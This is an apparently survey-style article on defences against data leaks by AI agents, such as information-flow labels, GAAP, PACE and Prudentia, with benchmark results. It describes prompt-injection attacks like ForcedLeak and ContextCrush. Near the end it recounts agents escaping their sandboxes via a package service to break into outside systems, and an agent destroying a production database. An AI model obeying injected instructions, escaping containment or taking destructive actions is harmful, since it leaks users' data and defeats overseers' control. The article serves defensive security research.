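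Some tasks require the agent to copy credentials, such as when a user says "copy everything". GPT-5.4 copied them in 81% of those runs. More informative are the runs where the user wanted a summary, report or script that didn't need the credentials. GPT-5.2 included them in 11.5% of these runs, GPT-5.4 in 13.5%, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 27.1%, DeepSeek V4 Flash in 36.5% and MiniMax M2.7 in 41.3%.

The route the data took affected leaks more than the choice of model did. When GPT-5.4 had to move data from a web page into a local file or database, it leaked a credential in 74.4% of runs. When it only worked near secrets, for example by writing tests in the same folder, it never leaked one. This supports the idea that risk comes from the combination of tools. But most of the destinations were on the user's own systems, so the tools that wrote to them have no E, and a trifecta check would have allowed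 nearly all of these leaks. To catch them, a host would need labels recording who can open each folder and table.

Detailed instructions in the system prompt cut GPT-5.4's rate of avoidable leaks from 13.9% to 0.3%. They had less effect on MiniMax M2.7, whose leak rate across all risky tasks fell from 50.9% to 26.9%.

Li, Sun and colleagues also tried a guard that tracks the secret strings and blocks writes containing them. They ran DeepSeek V4 Flash on the browser tasks 39 times with the guard and 39 times without it. Leaks occurred in 79.5% of runs without the guard and 51.3% with it, while task completion hardly changed (76.9% without, 79.5% with). The guard is therefore only a partial defence. This was also a small pilot with one model, and the runs with and without the guard used different versions of the code.

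### One permission for each value and recipient

Stanley, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data*, built GAAP (Guaranteed Accounting for Agent Privacy), which asks the user who may receive which piece of data:

1. GAAP keeps private values, such as the user's date of birth, in a database. The model sees only their names.
2. The model writes a plan made of tool calls and "if" statements. GAAP follows each value through the plan, including values that only decide which branch runs.
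3. Before a call, GAAP checks whether the user has allowed these values to go to this recipient. If there is no record, it asks, and normally saves the answer.
4. GAAP logs what it has disclosed. If an airline later returns a booking confirmation, GAAP labels it with the private data the user has already sent to that airline.

Tool annotations declare where data goes. For example, the annotation for `send_mail` identifies the `to` argument as the recipient. With annotations, GAAP asks for permission to share one file with one address, rather than the whole file system with everyone the email server can reach. An annotation can also record what a service might return later. For example, a food-ordering tool returns the items ordered but never the password, so its output doesn't need the password's label. Writing the annotations took the researchers minutes per server. If a server has none,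 GAAP treats every response as if it may contain everything the user has ever sent there.

The researchers ran 20 tasks with 48 tools and tried seven prompt injections on each task, using GPT-5.6 Sol. GAAP leaked no private data. All seven injections worked on at least some tasks against an unprotected agent. Five worked against a defence in which a second model judges each call, and five worked against one in which an isolated model writes the policy.

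GAAP completed two fewer tasks than the unprotected agent. It did about as well on AgentDojo and 10% worse on AgentDyn, a benchmark of 60 tasks with more unexpected turns. On those two benchmarks, the researchers assumed that the user approved every disclosure, so the figures show any performance lost to planning in advance but not to refusals.

Running both benchmarks with GAAP cost about $81 in model fees instead of $28, and the average task took 188 seconds instead of 28. Over a series of 100 tasks, the user got an average of 1.5 questions per task, which would have been 3.8 without saved answers.

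### Comparing a call with what the user asked for

*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks each tool call in two ways just before it runs. A path check looks for private or untrusted data that could flow into a call with unsafe effects. An effect check compares what the call will do with what the user requested. For this, each tool's schema has to declare the operation, the resource it acts on, whether the change lasts, and which arguments determine these properties. PACE refuses any call to a tool without such a schema.

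PACE was tested on eight benchmarks with GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.8 27B. On AgentDojo, the most effective type of attack succeeded 48% to 100% of the time against unprotected agents, depending on the model, and 0% to 8% of the time with PACE. No model lost more than three percentage points of task completion. An automated search for new attacks beat the unprotected agent on 21 of 30 targets and PACE on none. PACE's weakest result was on an enhanced version of InjecAgent, where 31% of attacks still succeeded against GPT-5.6 Luna.

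PACE's proofs cover a stricter version than the one in these tests. The tested version can restore a call that the path check blocked if the effect check accepts it, so the guarantee that no unsafe path remains may no longer hold.

### What the tool labels contribute

The table separates what each system takes from a tool's declaration from what it needs besides.

| System | What each tool declares | What else the software needs | Evidence |
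|---|---|---|---|
| SAMOS | confidentiality of reads and writes | nothing | one case study |
| FIDES | a policy for calls | labels on fields in each result | AgentDojo |
| GAAP | the recipient, and what a service may return | a label on each private value, the user's permissions | 20 tasks, 7 attacks each |
| PACE | the effects of a call | the origin of each argument, the user's request | eight benchmarks |
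| MCPHunt's guard | whether a call writes | the secret strings themselves | 39 paired runs |

Only SAMOS relies on tool labels alone, and Ntousakis demonstrated it on a single attack. FIDES and *APPA* also stopped every attack in their tests, but both tracked labels on the data as well. This is good evidence that software can block leaks if it has accurate labels for both tools and data. Nobody has measured on a benchmark how many tasks an agent can finish when the host has only three flags per tool.

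The larger systems still need the declarations. GAAP can't generate a sensible question about an email without a declaration of which argument holds the address, and PACE can't compare a call with the user's request without a declaration of what the call does.

### Why labels accumulate

The main drawback of enforcement is that it must give everything a model writes the labels of everything the model has read. If an agent has read fifty public pages and one private note, even a sentence it copies word for word from a public page counts as private.

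A small calculation shows how quickly this happens. Suppose one tool result in ten is private and one in ten is untrusted, independently of each other. After n results, the probability that S contains both P and U is

(1 − 0.9ⁿ)²,

which is 42% after 10 results, 77% after 20 and 92% after 30. The rates are invented, but any constant rates lead to the same end. From that point on, the host refuses every external send or asks about it, however harmless. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls this label explosion.

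Li, Wang and colleagues measured something close to it by switching PACE's checks on and off for Qwen 3.8 27B across 1,167 test cases from their benchmarks. All figures are percentages.

| Checks in use | Attacks succeeding, AgentDojo | Tasks completed, AgentDojo | Attacks succeeding, AgentDyn | Tasks completed, AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4 | 76.8 | 25.0 | 66.7 |
| Path check only | 0 | 13.6 | 0 | 0 |
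| Effect check only | 0 | 64.6 | 1.7 | 36.7 |
| All of PACE | 0 | 67.2 | 0 | 33.3 |

The path check stopped the attacks by intervening in most calls. On AgentDyn, it proposed intervening in 5,842 of 6,647. Agents completed tasks again only when the effect check could let through calls that the user had asked for. Even then, PACE halved the completion rate on this selection of AgentDyn tasks, although it lowered the rate by no more than three points on the full benchmark. A benchmark-wide average can therefore hide a group of tasks that the defence makes very hard.

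### Finer tracking and its weaknesses

If software could determine which inputs the model had used, it could drop the labels of the rest. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests three lines of research. The first would replace yes/no labels with a measure of how much information the output carries about each input. Someone would then have to set a threshold, and a short password contains so little information that it could fall below it. The second would remove or alter an input and check whether the agent still takes the same action. This requires extra runs of the model, and if two poisoned pages give the same instruction, removing only one does not change the action. The third, and most ambitious, would trace the flow of information inside the model, which requires an account of its workings reliable enough to base security on.

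*Ghost in the Agent* describes NeuroTaint, a program that already combines some of these ideas. It compares the meaning of what an agent read with the meaning of what it sent, so it catches a patient's record that the agent has reworded. If it finds no match, it checks whether the agent would have made the call without the suspicious text. On 400 scenarios that the researchers built, NeuroTaint found 93.5% of the flows from a source to a sink, and 92.1% of its alarms were correct. FIDES scored 0.52 on these two measures combined, compared with 0.93 for NeuroTaint, partly because FIDES flags any path from reading a web page to writing a report, even if nothing from the page ends up in the report.

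But NeuroTaint examines the log after the agent has finished, so a company can use it to discover a leak but not to prevent one. Using it to decide what data to let out would also be risky. Keeping too many labels annoys users, but a host that dropped labels based on NeuroTaint's results would miss about one flow in fifteen, and an attacker could keep rewording the text until it was among the flows missed.

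Influence-based labels have the same difficulty. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) credits Siddiqui and colleagues with a method of this kind, which derives more permissive labels from the context. A permissive label is useful when it is right, but security then depends partly on the estimate of influence.

GAAP tracks data exactly by keeping it away from the planning model, but this causes problems when the plan has to anticipate what the data will contain. In one task, the plan used a second model to find the latest email about resetting a password. That model picked a message from an unsafe address, and the rest of the plan used the message without checking it. GAAP can instead show the data to the planner and let it write a new plan, but every call in the new plan then carries the data's labels, and labels start to accumulate again.

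### Planning around the labels

An agent can also avoid collecting labels it doesn't need. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* presents Prudentia, an agent built on FIDES whose model is given the policies. Each tool's description declares whether its calls are consequential, send data out or are always allowed. The model can see the label of its context, and before it opens a hidden variable, it has to explain why it needs the contents and list the calls it will make afterwards.

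Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a piece of untrusted data, which means treating it as trusted from then on. If an email lists ten tasks that each need a consequential call, the user would normally have to approve all ten calls, but endorsing the email lets the agent make them without asking. The risk is that the user overlooks an instruction hidden in the email and so approves whatever it leads to. Prudentia deliberately has no equivalent for private data. Whether it is all right to release something depends on where it is going, so the user has to approve each call.

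The paper measures the benefit by how often an agent needs a person's approval. Let v(τ) be the number of calls in a run τ that don't comply with the policy and so need approval. The human-in-the-loop load is the sum of v(τ) over the tasks the agent completes. TCR@k is the share of all tasks that the agent completes with v(τ) ≤ k, so TCR@0 is the share it completes without any approvals.

The researchers compared four agents on AgentDojo. The basic agent has no labels and asks before every consequential call, as some coding assistants do. These are the results with OpenAI's o3-mini:

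| Agent | Completed with no approvals (TCR@0) | Approvals needed over all completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 24.3% | 48.2 |
| Basic with label checks | 35.5% | 32.4 |
| FIDES | 50.1% | 18.8 |
| Prudentia | 59.1% | about 17 |

With the newer o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19.2 approvals, roughly one for every four tasks it completed, while FIDES needed 36.8. Prudentia completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% against 75.7%).

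Earlier studies compared a protected agent that gets no help with an unprotected agent that never has to ask the user. These figures show that labels reduce interruptions when the unprotected agent does have to ask. But most of the hosts that Yao and colleagues examined don't ask by default, so labels would mean more questions for their users.

On WASP, a benchmark of attacks on agents that use a browser, Prudentia blocked every attack and needed no approvals in 84 cases per model. The attacks diverted the basic agent in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the model and website. The tasks suit the method, since an agent can post a comment or upvote a post without reading what strangers wrote. The same paper reports that FIDES performs similarly to Prudentia on WASP, but when Li, Wang and colleagues ran FIDES on that benchmark, 24% to 40% of attacks succeeded. The two teams probably labelled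 the web pages differently or applied different policies. If so, FIDES's results depend partly on how each team configured it.

### Whether useful agents need all three capabilities

A common objection to the trifecta rule is that an agent without one of the three capabilities isn't much use. Figures from Noma Security, which sells protection for AI agents, seem to support this. The company analysed hundreds of popular MCP servers and skills (text files of instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of work). According to Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution risk*, half of the servers that can communicate externally also take in untrusted input and have access to sensitive data. The static check would refuse each of those servers even if the agent used no others.

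Zhao and colleagues got a very different result from their 1,360 public servers. Of the 96 with a tool that could send data out, only two also had both other capabilities. They counted a capability only if a test run confirmed it, which reduced 5,666 suspicious tools to 1,062, so their figure may be closer to what an attacker could demonstrably use. They also included many obscure, single-purpose servers. Noma looked at popular servers and sorted them into risk categories, so its figure may be closer to what companies install.

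The difference matters less once a user connects several servers. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) gives the example of a product manager who connects an agent to a data warehouse, two project trackers, email and a customer support system. This setup is ordinary, and together the servers have P, U and E several times over. The paper recommends enabling tools selectively, but says non-technical users are unlikely to recognise the risk.

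A static check on everything a user has installed would refuse many ordinary agents, so the objection is right about toolsets. It is less convincing about tasks, because Costa and colleagues found that an agent could plan more than half of the tasks in each of AgentDojo's four settings without seeing any untrusted data.

The product manager could therefore use one session for reading support tickets and another for querying the warehouse. This is secure if nothing carries over between them, but people's work can't always be split this way. In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) discuss a user who asks an agent to comment on an issue in GitLab, a site for sharing code, and then to summarise the same issue. Resetting the context between the two requests is safe, but the agent loses what it learned from the first.

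The running check can require approval only at the dangerous step, so the session doesn't have to be split. Prudentia averaged one approval per four tasks and GAAP averaged 1.5 questions per task, which suggests that the interruptions are tolerable, at least for the kinds of task in these tests.

Limiting who a tool can send data to avoids even that question. If the agent's email tool can write only to colleagues who may see the warehouse data, it no longer has E, and the manager can use it after reading anything. GAAP does the same for single values by recording, for example, that the airline may have the passport number. But the administrator has to keep the list of recipients up to date, and the next case shows what can happen otherwise.

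### Leaks to approved recipients

Salesforce's AI agent, Agentforce, could load images only from addresses on an approved list. Help Net Security describes an attack called ForcedLeak, in which someone submitted a sales enquiry containing hidden instructions through a web form. When an employee asked the agent to process the enquiry, the agent looked up confidential customer records and put them into the address of an image. The address belonged to a domain still on Salesforce's list, so the request went through. A label saying that the agent could send data only to approved domains would have been correct, but it would not have prevented the leak.

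Saved permissions can go wrong in the same way. Once a user lets GAAP send `feedback.txt` to a client, GAAP doesn't prompt the user again for that file and client. If a colleague then adds salaries to the file without using GAAP, the old permission would appear to cover the salaries too.

A recipient can also be a place that many people can read. In another attack in Noma's collection, ContextCrush, instructions hidden in a documentation library made a coding agent copy local files into a GitHub issue that the attacker controlled. A developer who had approved GitHub as a destination would have approved sending files to that issue too.

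### Harm without an external send

Other attacks do damage without sending data out. In July 2025 a hacker used a GitHub pull request to plant a prompt in Amazon Q, an extension for the code editor VS Code. The prompt directed the agent to wipe the user's files and delete their cloud resources. In the same month, Replit's coding agent destroyed a production database with more than 1,200 executive records, with no attacker involved. Security Boulevard's *The Half of Agent Security You're Not Governing* (2026) uses both cases to argue that how much damage an agent can do is what matters, not which of three properties it has. Noma found that 60% of the servers it examined could change state or data, making this the most common risk.

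The trifecta rule doesn't cover deletion, but a user who sees that an agent passed a trifecta check may well assume the agent is safe in general. GAAP has the same limit. It protects only confidentiality, so an injected instruction can still change what the agent does as long as no private data goes anywhere new.

Secrets can also end up in the wrong place on the user's own machine. *Weighing the Envelope* (2026) reports a test in which a task could be completed only with a malicious tool. A warning label on the tool reduced the rate at which data left the machine from 100% to 1.7%. But sensitive information leaked locally in 137 of the 180 labelled runs, and in 81 of those the agent never called the tool. Some agents read the tool's code and then searched for the secrets themselves.

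### The same label on a safe and an unsafe use

Li, Wang and colleagues give an example in which even a perfect label can't distinguish a safe skill from one that leaks a password. Two mail skills have identical code that always calls `send_email`. One skill's instructions tell the model to fill in a fixed template, and the other's tell it to copy a password into the message. `send_email` has the label E in both cases, which is a reason to check the call but doesn't show whether the message contains the password. The researchers prove that a reviewer whose evidence can't distinguish the two skills can't safely exempt either from runtime checks.

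Tool declarations also don't cover skills, because a skill is text, not a tool. A host that loads a skill from a stranger should add U to S, as it would after reading a stranger's email. Security Boulevard points out that a company can see an agent load a skill but can't trace a later deletion to a particular line in the skill.

### Hidden channels

A label covers only the ways of sending data that its author thought of. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* discusses an incident in which agents escaped their restrictions during internal tests at OpenAI, where some of the models' usual safeguards were switched off. The agents ran in separate sandboxes without direct internet access, but all of them could download software packages through a shared service. They used it to pass messages to one another and to make arbitrary requests to the internet, and went on to break into systems at Hugging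 Face, a company that hosts AI models. Downloading a package looks like a read, so to label the service correctly, someone would have had to recognise that it could also send requests anywhere and that one agent could leave data there for another.

Checks that look for the secret itself have gaps too. PACE recognises a password in several standard encodings, but not if the agent paraphrases it, translates it or sends it in pieces. *APPA* excludes leaks through timing from its guarantees. A refusal can also leak information if an attacker can see that an expected message never arrived. GAAP handles this by letting the plan continue after a blocked call and labelling the error message as private.

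### Approvals given by habit

All the systems that ask for approval rely on the user to read the question. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* warns of confirmation fatigue, in which people who see many prompts begin to approve them without thinking. In one of GAAP's tasks, the user had to answer 57 prompts when GAAP didn't save answers and seven when it did. Saving answers reduces fatigue, but it also turns one careless "yes" into a permission that lasts until the user revokes it.

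None of these evaluations measured how well people answer permission requests. Stanley and colleagues supplied most of the permissions in advance and the rest by hand. Prudentia's scores are calculated as if the user approved every call in a task that turns out well and stopped every call caused by an attacker. A user has a better chance of doing that when the agent asks once in four tasks than when it asks about every call, but measuring how much better would require a study with real users.
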